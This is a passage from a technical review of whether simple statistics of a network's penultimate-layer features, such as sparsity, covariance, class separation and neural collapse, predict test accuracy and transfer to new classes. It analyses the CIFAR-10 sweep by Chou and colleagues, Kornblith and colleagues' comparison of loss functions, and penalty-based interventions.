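$$\text{share of active neurons}=\frac{F}{\lVert x\rVert^2\,g^2}.$$

$F$ is a weighted sum of sharpness measures, so a lower value means a flatter minimum. The other two quantities are the size of the layer's inputs, $\lVert x\rVert$, and the size of the loss gradient at its activations, $g$. (They call the left side "activation sparsity", although a lower value means more zeros.)

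By this equation, a flatter minimum means fewer active neurons only if the denominator stays the same. Peng and colleagues observe that the denominator grows faster than $F$ during training. If $F$ doubled and the denominator grew tenfold, the share of active neurons would fall from 50% to 10% even though the minimum had become sharper. Their derivation also covers only training examples.

Training settings can also make a feature statistic correlate with accuracy. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that features become sparser the longer training keeps large step sizes. If large steps also improve accuracy, step size alone could make sparsity and accuracy correlate.

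The last step, from flatness to accuracy, is weak too. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests eight measures one at a time, calculating the share of network pairs in which the network with the lower value has the larger generalisation gap. No measure keeps this share low in every setting. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, even the best measure ranks 16.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Proving that sparsity is linked to flatness would therefore not prove that it is linked to accuracy.

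### Can a curve or the choice of layer reconcile the results?

Taken at face value, Huesmann and colleagues' results favour dense activations, while the argument from flat minima favours sparse ones. The two would be compatible if accuracy peaked at moderate sparsity. Suppose five networks have sparsities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and accuracies of 70%, 85%, 90%, 85% and 70%. Pearson's $r$ is 0.96 for the first three, −0.96 for the last three and 0 for all five. Two groups studying different ranges of sparsity could therefore correctly report correlations of opposite sign.

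This explanation fits almost any result unless someone states beforehand where the peak lies. Untrained networks also make the curve look better supported than it is. Their inaccuracy comes from the lack of training, and nobody choosing between trained models needs a statistic to rule them out. A single curve for all layers also can't describe the results of Li, You and colleagues, in which fully random labels pushed early and late layers of the same network in opposite directions.

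Differences in the layers studied and the definitions used explain more of the disagreement. Huesmann and colleagues measured the relative strength of filters before the ReLU, mostly in convolutional layers. The transformer studies counted zeros in expanded layers of 3,072 entries. The feature vector that reaches the output layer has 768 entries and, after layer normalisation, almost no zeros. One of these quantities can rise while another falls without the results conflicting, and none of them is the sparsity of the penultimate layer.

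For the penultimate layer, Chou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues, which found that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in the final layer (fewer coordinates needed to describe the cloud of feature vectors) tended to have higher test accuracy. Intrinsic dimension is a geometric measure, not one of the four simple statistics. Chou and colleagues' own experiments are a weak test of whether the statistics predict accuracy, because many of their networks had nearly identical training and test accuracy, even though their features differed markedly in how well they worked for new classes.

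## Do they predict how well features transfer to new classes?

Among networks of the same architecture, the simple statistics often correlate with how well features transfer to new classes, but the strength of the correlation varies widely, and for some statistics its sign also changes. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Chou and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), and Kornblith and colleagues varied the loss function.

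### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they trained 48 networks with the classic optimiser, SGD, using three random seeds for each combination of four learning rates and four levels of weight decay. For five architectures, they repeated this with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Every network had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy.

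To measure transfer, they trained linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. They also probed ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on a subset of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Probe accuracy varied far more than test accuracy, and its axis in the scatter plots on their poster runs from 40% to 80%.

The table shows how each marker, computed on CIFAR-10 test images, correlates with probe accuracy (Pearson's $r$). The values come from the heatmap on the poster by Chou and colleagues. The last column is one of the GLUE measures, for comparison.

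| Networks | Test accuracy | Sparsity | Covariance | Distance | Angle | Within-class distance | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-34, SGD | −0.16 | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50, SGD | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| VGG-13, SGD | −0.49 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
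| VGG-16, SGD | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.58 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MobileNet, SGD | −0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.35 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SGD | −0.53 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.52 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
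| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.58 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet, AdamW | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121, AdamW | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, SGD, ImageNet probe | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| VGG-19, SGD, ImageNet probe | −0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.63 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

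Chou and colleagues describe the correlations of measures like sparsity as weak and inconsistent. Sparsity's correlation is inconsistent, rising in DenseNet-121 from 0 with SGD to 0.78 with AdamW. But it is at least 0.60 in 11 of the 16 rows, so it is not generally weak. The low correlations for EfficientNet-B0 may be due to its activation function, which rarely outputs an exact zero.

The sparsity column may show activation density instead, so its positive values could mean that networks with more active features transferred better, or that they transferred worse. The comparison of loss functions below favours the first reading, because the network with the densest features transferred best there.

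Covariance and distance are positively correlated with transfer in most rows, and the two correlations are often nearly equal. For the VGG, MobileNet and EfficientNet-B0 networks trained with SGD, the correlations differ by at most 0.04. Both statistics grow with the total variance of the features, so the two correlations are probably a single finding.

Mean pairwise angle is the least useful of the four statistics. Its correlation is negative in nine rows and positive in seven, and changing the optimiser reverses the sign in DenseNet-121. Anyone using it to choose between networks would first have to probe some of them to find out which sign applies.

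Test accuracy has the same problem in a more extreme form. In the VGG-19s trained with SGD its correlation with transfer is −0.96, stronger than that of any other marker in the heatmap. In the VGG-19s trained with AdamW it is 0.41. The main advantage of effective dimension is therefore that its sign is the same in all 16 rows, so a user knows in advance which network to prefer. (One sentence on the poster associates a larger effective dimension with failure, but the heatmap and the paper both show the reverse.)

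### Why within-class distance is more consistent

Of the statistics in the table that compare feature vectors directly, within-class distance is the most reliable. Its correlation is positive in every row, between 0.35 and 0.92. Pooled distance is close to useless in the ResNets trained with SGD, where its correlations are between −0.17 and 0.04, but within-class distance has correlations between 0.43 and 0.69 in the same networks.

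The likely reason is that pooled distance combines two quantities that can move in opposite directions. With classes of equal size, the total variance of the features is the average variance inside the classes plus the variance of the class means. If these two terms are 2 and 8 in one network and 1 and 9 in another, the mean squared distance over all pairs is about 20 in both, because it is twice the total variance. It does not reflect the tighter classes in the second network, where the mean squared distance inside classes is about 2, compared with 4 in the first.

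Chou and colleagues also define within-class versions of sparsity, covariance and angle, but the heatmap has only the pooled versions of these. It does include several spectral and class-aware measures:

| Marker | Lowest $r$ | Median $r$ | Highest $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
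| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |

The median is 0.68 for sparsity and 0.70 for within-class distance, so both do slightly better than numerical rank by this standard. The value for NC1 is negative in three of the five AdamW rows. Participation ratio is almost as good as effective dimension in most rows, but it fails in two AdamW rows, with 0.24 for VGG-19 and 0.20 for EfficientNet-B0.

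Chou and colleagues suspect that the GLUE measures work better because they concentrate on the points that matter for classification. The participation ratio results support this only partly, since that measure ignores the other classes and still does nearly as well most of the time. More broadly, they interpret low effective dimension and utility as signs of overspecialisation, meaning that a network relies on a small set of features that happen to work for its training classes, as when it recognises cows by the grass around them. The sweep's results are consistent with this, but they don't show which features any of the networks use.

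### How much weight the correlations can bear

Each correlation uses 48 networks, trained with three seeds for each of 16 combinations of settings. If networks that differ only in seed give similar results, the effective sample size is closer to 16. For a correlation of 0.60, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.76 with 48 independent networks, but from 0.15 to 0.84 with 16. Some rows may also include fewer than 48 networks. The significance level printed beside the EfficientNet-B0 plot for AdamW corresponds to about 32, perhaps because the others missed the accuracy thresholds.

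The two ImageNet rows seem to use the same SGD-trained networks as the CIFAR-100 rows, so they are not an independent test of the markers. Their correlations are nearly the same as those for CIFAR-100, which indicates that networks good for one set of new classes tend to be good for the other.

With SGD, the sweep is also narrower for the ResNets than for the other architectures. The highest learning rate is 8 times the lowest for the ResNets and 27 times the lowest for the others, and the ratios for weight decay are the same. A narrower sweep produces less variation in a marker, which tends to lower its correlation with transfer. This may explain why sparsity, covariance and distance do poorly in the larger ResNets, but not why they do poorly in DenseNet-121, where the sweep was wide.

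The sweep varies only two settings, and Jiang and colleagues warn that correlations can be misleading in this situation. Sparsity, covariance, distance, NC1, participation ratio and effective dimension all have correlations between 0.85 and 0.93 in the VGG-16s trained with SGD. This could be because the learning rate affects all six.

The scale of the activations is another possible confounder. In the ResNet-18s trained with AdamW, networks with larger within-class distances transferred better ($r=0.70$), while networks with a larger effective radius transferred much worse ($r=-0.93$). Of these two statistics, only the distance depends on the scale of the activations, so the simplest explanation for both results is that the networks that transferred better had larger activations overall. Larger activations can make a probe train faster without making the classes any easier to separate.

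Chou and colleagues trained their probes on released ImageNet networks at a fixed initial learning rate. If they did the same in the CIFAR-10 sweep, part of the correlation for covariance and distance may come from feature scale alone. Scaling every network's features to the same average length before training the probe would test this. Participation ratio does not depend on scale, so scale cannot explain its results.

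### Nine loss functions

Kornblith and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with much larger images. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses, after tuning the settings of each loss separately. Some losses change the target, as label smoothing does by moving a little of the probability from the correct class to all the others. Some limit the scores or the last layer's weights, and dropout switches off random features during training. For each network they fitted linear probes on eight datasets, choosing the strength of the L2 penalty from 45 values, so the scale of the features is unlikely to explain their results.

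The table orders the losses by class separation. The columns for Food-101 (dishes), Birdsnap (bird species) and Pets give linear-probe accuracy, and the last column gives the average over all eight datasets after full fine-tuning.

| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap | Pets | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 55.4% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
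| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 53.6% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 73.4% | 52.3% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 72.6% | 53.6% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8% | 66.3% | 50.7% | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Extra L2 penalty on last layer | 0.572 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 51.5% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.1% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
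| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 45.4% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 21.8% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Class separation had a Spearman correlation of −0.93 with average probe accuracy over the eight datasets. Excluding squared error, an outlier in the table, only changes this to −0.90. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the experiment with Inception v3, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet, and their averages give a correlation of −0.95.

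Several checks rule out simple explanations for the better transfer of softmax features. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images and learns no weights, also did best with plain softmax features on most datasets. Training took from 146 to 196 passes over the data, depending on the loss, but softmax was ahead on most datasets throughout. Subtracting the mean before computing the cosines changed class separation by less than 0.01 for every loss.

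The pattern also held for chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. In a test on 22,431 images, softmax features were significantly better than all others at detecting four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

Sparser features also tended to transfer worse. Softmax had the least sparse features and the best average transfer, while the three losses whose features had under 25% non-zero entries (logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error) had the worst. Sparsity also accounts for the clearest exception to the ranking by class separation. Logit normalisation has lower class separation than the extra L2 penalty or the logit penalty, but its features are much sparser and transfer worse on average.

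### Changing one number

The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single number within one loss. Cosine softmax computes the score of class $k$ as

$$z_k=\frac{\cos(w_k,x)}{\tau}+b_k,$$

where $x$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ the weights of the class, $b_k$ a constant and $\tau$ the temperature. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the temperature limits how far apart the scores can be.

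A short calculation shows how this affects the features. Ignore the constants, and suppose that all 999 wrong classes have the same score. To give the correct class a probability of 99%, its score must be higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.99\times999}{0.01}\approx 11.5.$$

At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.115 between the cosines is enough. At 0.08 the difference must be 0.92, so the feature vector must point almost exactly along the weights of its own class and be nearly at right angles to the weights of every other class. A higher temperature therefore pushes the feature vectors of images in the same class towards the same direction.

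| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Pets | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% | 92.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% | 91.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 91.0% | 64.2% |
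| 0.07 | 77.5% | 0.738 | 29.1% | 90.2% | 61.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 89.3% | 58.9% |

Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stays within 0.1 points while average probe accuracy falls by almost 11 points. This is the best evidence in either study that compressing the classes harms transfer, because the experimenters changed only the temperature and ImageNet accuracy barely changed. It doesn't prove that class separation is the cause, since the temperature may also change other properties of the features.

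Class separation also does not fully predict transfer, because networks with similar class separation can transfer differently. The extra L2 penalty gives a class separation of 0.572 and an average probe accuracy of 72.4%, while cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.04 gives 0.562 and 69.7%. Plain softmax matches the average transfer of cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.01, although their class separations are 0.349 and 0.236. A user could rank the temperatures of one loss by class separation with some confidence, but two different losses with similar values are harder to rank.

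Source accuracy can improve with little change in class separation. When Kornblith and colleagues trained softmax networks with AutoAugment, which distorts the training images in many ways, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.7% and class separation rose only from 0.349 to 0.353.

### When compression helps

In both tables, Pets is the only one of the eight datasets where slightly higher class separation gave better results. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to its overlap with ImageNet, which includes 25 of the 37 Pets breeds as classes. Translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into Pets breeds, with no new training, gives 71.2% accuracy. The same method gives 4.0% on Stanford Cars and 7.6% on flowers.

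CIFAR-10 seems to contradict this explanation, because low separation works best there even though nine of its ten classes correspond to ImageNet classes. But the classes correspond only loosely. The class "dog" covers 90 ImageNet breeds, and separating those breeds doesn't help when they all have the same label. CIFAR images are also far smaller than the ones the network was trained on.

A more direct test by Kornblith and colleagues supports the explanation. They replaced each network's output layer with a new one trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40 validation images per class. Softmax features, which were the best for new classes, did worst, and features with high class separation did much better. Compression is useful when the target classes are the same as the source classes and labelled examples are scarce. Using low compression as a marker of good features would therefore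 lead to the wrong choice of network for such a task.

### Corrupted images

The best predictor also changes when the classes stay the same but the images are degraded. Chou and colleagues tested their SGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, and reported results for six: noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Overall, test accuracy best predicted performance on the corrupted images. The relations between geometry and performance differed from one corruption to another, and the link between compressed classes and poor performance seen in the experiments with new classes did not hold here.

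The loss functions show a similar contrast on corrupted ImageNet images, where Kornblith and colleagues measured an error score (lower is better). Plain softmax, which has the lowest class separation and the best features for new classes, had the worst score at 75.9. Cosine softmax had the best at 72.5, though it does worse than plain softmax on new classes. Across the nine losses, the error score has a rank correlation of −0.67 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.64 with class separation, so losses with higher accuracy or greater separation tend to be more robust.

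### After full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning removes most of the differences in accuracy between loss functions on the other datasets, as it did on Stanford Cars. Average accuracy ranges only from 85.1% to 86.4%. Softmax is in the middle of that range, although it was far ahead on most datasets with linear probes. A large gap remains on SUN397, a collection of scenes, where softmax reaches 63.4% and cosine softmax 56.9%.

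Kornblith and colleagues explain this by noting that the choice of loss mainly affects the late layers. In the softmax network they tested, fine-tuning also changed those layers the most, so it overwrites much of what distinguished the networks. Their result comes from datasets with about 2,000 to 76,000 training images.

### Why sparsity is less consistent in the sweep

Sparsity separates the best loss from the three worst, while its correlation with transfer in the CIFAR-10 sweep ranges from 0 to 0.85. The simplest explanation is the size of the differences. Moving from 92.8% non-zero entries to under 25% is a very large change, and changing the learning rate or the weight decay may produce a much smaller one. If the spread of a marker shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, while the relation and the noise around it stay the same, a correlation of $r$ becomes

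$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

With $r=0.93$ and $u=0.25$, the new correlation is 0.53. Averaging also makes a difference. Kornblith and colleagues average eight networks for each loss, which removes most of the random variation between training runs, whereas each point in the sweep is a single network.

The settings may also produce different kinds of zeros. A loss function acts directly on the output layer, so it can change sparsity and class separation together, for instance by favouring features that respond to only one class, which are of little use for new classes. A high learning rate could instead leave some features at zero on every image, which lowers the density without changing how the other features respond. The overall share of zeros cannot distinguish these cases. They could be distinguished by counting the features that are always zero separately, or by computing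 sparsity within each class, because a feature that responds to only one class is active on most of that class's images.

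## Does changing a statistic during training change generalisation?

In the CIFAR-10 sweep, the learning rate may have affected both the statistics and transfer, so the correlations do not show whether the statistics themselves affect transfer. To find out, experimenters have to change a statistic, keep everything else the same, and see whether generalisation changes. Most do this by adding a penalty to the training loss, so that training lowers both the statistic and the classification error.

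Changing one statistic while keeping everything else the same is hard, because a penalty on that statistic changes the network's weights, which also determine every other property of the features.

### A control for one side effect

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out one such side effect. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97. On this task, a network memorises its training examples early but gets new ones right only thousands of steps later, a pattern called grokking. They measured the entropy of the penultimate layer's covariance eigenvalues, scaled so that 1 means equal variance in every direction and 0 means all variance lies in a single direction. In ordinary runs, the network generalised after 14,360 steps on average, by which point the entropy had fallen to about 0.61.

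To keep the entropy from falling, researchers replaced each feature vector during training with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's vector. The networks generalised about 5,000 steps later than in ordinary runs. Mixing might also have changed the size of the weights, so the researchers repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match the ordinary runs. The delay grew to 8,304 steps among the 28 of 30 networks that generalised within the time limit.

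Weight size therefore doesn't seem to explain the delay, but entropy may not explain it either. If the two mixed examples are unrelated, the covariance matrix of the mixed vectors is

$$(0.9^2+0.1^2)\,\Sigma=0.82\,\Sigma.$$

Mixing shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor, so by itself it leaves the entropy unchanged. But it also contaminates each example with features that usually belong to a different answer, which could slow learning. The entropy would then stay high because the network had not yet found the solution. Truong and colleagues do not claim to have fully proved causation. They also found that in simple fully connected networks the entropy fell but the networks never generalised.

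### Penalties on covariance

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, noticed that more training data and dropout both reduced overfitting on CIFAR-100, and that both also reduced covariance. They asked whether the link was causal and tested it with a penalty called DeCov:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DeCov}}=\tfrac12\left(\lVert C\rVert_F^2-\lVert\mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert^2\right)=\sum_{j<k}C_{jk}^2.$$

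Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over one batch of inputs. The subtraction removes the variances, so the penalty is the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features. The table compares networks trained without and with the penalty. None of them used dropout.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% → 88.8% | 75.2% → 79.7% | 24.8 → 9.1 |
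| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% → 77.9% | 38.5% → 40.3% | 61.3 → 37.6 |
| ImageNet | 71.7% → 68.3% | 58.7% → 58.9% | 13.0 → 9.5 |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrank every time, mostly because the networks fitted their training data less well. On CIFAR-100, lower training accuracy accounts for 21.9 points of the 23.7-point reduction. Test accuracy rose clearly on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet.

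Cogswell and colleagues tested whether DeCov merely acts like weight decay. It does not, since the best weight decay they could find gave only 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also built a task where correlated features should do harm. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and in training a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test images had no such pattern. DeCov raised test accuracy from 96.8% to 98.0% on the right digit, which was easier to predict from the other digit in training, and from 97.9% to 98.7% on the left. This is what one would expect if decorrelation itself helps.

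Their AlexNet results on ImageNet fit that explanation less well, because the networks with the lowest covariance did not always generalise best. DeCov reduced covariance far more than dropout did, but at higher image resolutions dropout gave validation accuracy about two points higher.

A network can also lower the DeCov penalty by shrinking its features without decorrelating them. For the toy vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the penalty is 0.125. Dividing every entry by 10 reduces it to 0.0000125, and the output layer can compensate with weights ten times as large. Cogswell and colleagues point out that setting all the layer's weights to zero would minimise the penalty.

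Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, use a penalty that discourages shrinking:

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{C_{jj}}\right)+\frac{\beta}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}C_{jk}^2.$$

The first term penalises any feature whose standard deviation is below 1. Without the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the two terms are 0.167 and 0.074 for the toy vectors. Dividing the vectors by 10 almost eliminates the second term but raises the first to 0.906, so the total goes up at all the weights tested.

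Zhu and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with this penalty after every block of layers and fitted linear probes on eight other datasets. Average accuracy rose from 62.3% to 68.0% for a ResNet-50, but only by about one percentage point for ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer. The aircraft, flower and car datasets account for over four fifths of the ResNet-50's gain. The comparison is not fully controlled, because they downloaded the baseline networks instead of training them alongside their own, and tried up to 20 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

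A second experiment gives better evidence because it used the same training procedure with and without the penalty. The networks learned only the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, and a linear probe then classified images into the 100 classes within them. The penalty raised probe accuracy from 60.7% to 72.9%. On five subsets of ImageNet, the gains were 5 to 10 points.

Transfer improved, but it is less clear whether lower covariance in the penultimate layer was the reason. Zhu and colleagues do not report how far covariance fell. In a ConvNeXt, the variance within classes, relative to the squared distance between class means, doubled from 0.28 to 0.56. The penalty therefore also reduced neural collapse, which could explain the gain equally well. Earlier layers matter too, since penalising every block of a small ConvNeXt instead of only the penultimate layer raised average probe accuracy on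 six datasets from 66.4% to 69.9%.

### Penalties and budgets for sparsity

Huesmann and colleagues tested their sparsity measure by adding this term to the loss:

$$-\sum_i\frac{1}{r_i}\sum_{k=1}^{r_i}e^{H_{ik}}.$$

$H_{ik}$ is the entropy of the filters' relative responses at position $k$ of layer $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of positions. The exponential is the effective number of filters that respond, so the term rewards dense activity. The term pushed the sparsity measure close to zero within 15 passes over the data, and the test loss had not started rising after 300 passes. Peak test accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.2% with the term, compared with 38.5% for the plain network and 49.5% with batch normalisation.

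However, the other networks trained for only 30 passes. Longer training would probably not have helped the plain network much, because it had begun to overfit after four passes. But the 1.7-point lead over batch normalisation could be due to the extra training.

Huesmann and colleagues' measure rises when activations grow, so their penalty may also have worked simply by keeping activations small. They warn that identical responses from all filters would fully satisfy the penalty. It can therefore encourage the redundancy that DeCov penalises, yet both methods raised test accuracy. A shared side effect, such as smaller activations, might explain these gains better than either statistic.

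Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, controlled the number of active units directly by keeping only the largest fraction $r$ of activations at many points in a residual network, including one just before the final pooling. In one version, $r$ started at 1 and shrank by 2% with each pass over the data. When smoothed training accuracy had dropped 20 points below its best, $r$ returned to 1 and the cycle repeated. This version's best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for the same network without the limit. A second version with a different schedule also reached 88.0%.

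All runs used the same architecture, optimiser, random seed and number of passes. But each result comes from a single run, and a difference of about 110 images out of 10,000 could be ordinary variation between runs. The best accuracy also came after $r$ had returned to a fairly high value, so the experiment does not show that sparser features generalise better. If there is a real benefit, it may come from the alternation.

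The limit is also weaker than it looks, because the ReLU already sets many activations to zero. If half are zero, the limit removes nothing until $r$ falls below 0.5, which takes about 35 passes. Wang therefore recommends reporting the actual share of non-zero activations alongside $r$.

### Controlling neural collapse

Collapse, in which the features of each class cluster tightly, makes it easier to detect images that belong to none of the trained classes, but it tends to hurt transfer. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun and colleagues use different layers for the two tasks. The main network, called the encoder, produces the features used for transfer. Two further layers with fixed weights, called the projector, compress the classes for detection.

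To keep the encoder's classes spread out, they penalise vectors that lie close together:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\log\,\min_{i\ne n}\lVert u_n-u_i\rVert.$$

The $u_n$ are a batch's feature vectors scaled to length 1, so a network cannot lower this penalty just by enlarging its features. The table compares ordinary networks with the full method after training on 100 ImageNet classes. The errors are averages over eight other datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. A higher NC1 means weaker collapse.

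| Network | NC1 of transferred features | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 → 2.18 | 49.5% → 41.9% | 94.9% → 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 → 1.76 | 49.4% → 47.7% | 97.4% → 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 → 5.77 | 52.7% → 52.6% | 90.2% → 83.2% |

Collapse weakened in all three encoders, but transfer improved substantially only in VGG17. In the vision transformer, NC1 more than doubled and transfer error stayed the same.

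The full method changes several things at once, including the type of normalisation in VGG17 and ResNet-18. Variants of VGG17 help to separate them:

| Variant of the method | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.31 | 44.6% |
| Penalty weight 0.05 (standard) | 2.18 | 41.9% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 2.86 | 42.6% |
| Standard, but with batch normalisation | 1.40 | 52.0% |
| Standard, but with squared-error loss | 2.27 | 59.6% |

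The penalty accounts for 2.7 points of the improvement, and doubling its weight weakens collapse further without improving transfer. The last two rows show that NC1 explains little on its own, since switching to squared error leaves it almost unchanged but raises transfer error by nearly 18 points. There is a similar exception in detection, where a projector with one layer instead of two compresses the classes slightly more (NC1 of 0.38 instead of 0.39) but has an error of 87.4% instead of 65.1%.

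A smaller experiment supports the penalty more strongly. Harun and colleagues trained an ordinary VGG17 on only ten ImageNet classes and varied only the penalty weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 steadily reduced average transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0%, but increased error on the ten trained classes from 9.2% to 12.8%. Together with the temperature experiment, this is good evidence that training choices that keep feature vectors apart can improve transfer. However, the effective rank of the features also more than doubled, so the evidence does not show which statistic caused the improvement.

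There is also a limit to how much spread can help. In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on CIFAR-100 transferred better to CIFAR-10 as NC1 on the source data rose to about 1, but not beyond. In another set of networks, transfer kept improving as NC1 rose past 2. An untrained network has a high NC1 and transfers badly, so maximising NC1 cannot be the right goal.

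### When the statistic becomes the target

A statistic can predict generalisation among ordinarily trained networks because the process that produces good features also changes the statistic. A network trained with a penalty on the statistic can reduce the penalty in other ways, such as by shrinking its activations. The statistic may then no longer predict generalisation, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

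Li, Liu and colleagues measured NC1 on the target task's training images and found that pre-trained networks whose features collapsed more on those images usually had higher probe accuracy. They therefore proposed fine-tuning a network to make its features collapse as much as possible on them. Their method adjusts one middle layer and adds its output to the final features. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50.

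| Method | Aircraft: NC1 | Aircraft: accuracy | Pets: NC1 | Pets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.84 | 44.8% | 1.49 | 90.9% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 1.23 | 72.6% | 0.39 | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.25 | 83.5% | 0.12 | 86.3% |

On aircraft, accuracy rises with the strength of collapse across the whole range tested, but on Pets, full fine-tuning produces the strongest collapse and the lowest accuracy. A network that memorises a small training set also pulls the features of each class together, so a low NC1 on the training images cannot distinguish memorising from learning.

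Researchers who train with a penalty should therefore compare the networks on a measure that the penalty does not directly optimise. For DeCov, they can use the correlation coefficients between features, which do not depend on scale, to check whether training merely shrank the activations. They still need held-out accuracy to tell whether the change helped.

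## Can they rank different architectures and released models?

A marker can correlate perfectly with transfer within each of two architectures and still mislead someone choosing between the two architectures, as in the invented table of six networks in the first section.

Subtracting each architecture's averages from its networks' values would bring the correlation over all six back to 1, but a user who has downloaded one network of each architecture doesn't have those averages. The correlations in the CIFAR-10 sweep also apply to one architecture at a time, so they don't show whether the statistics can rank networks of different architectures.

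Martin and Mahoney's metric Alpha worked among networks of equal depth but reversed when they pooled the depths. They also tested the log spectral norm, a measure of the size of the weights, which failed in the opposite way. In the competition's second task, it was lower in better networks when they pooled all depths, as theory predicts, but tended to be higher in better networks when they compared networks of equal depth.

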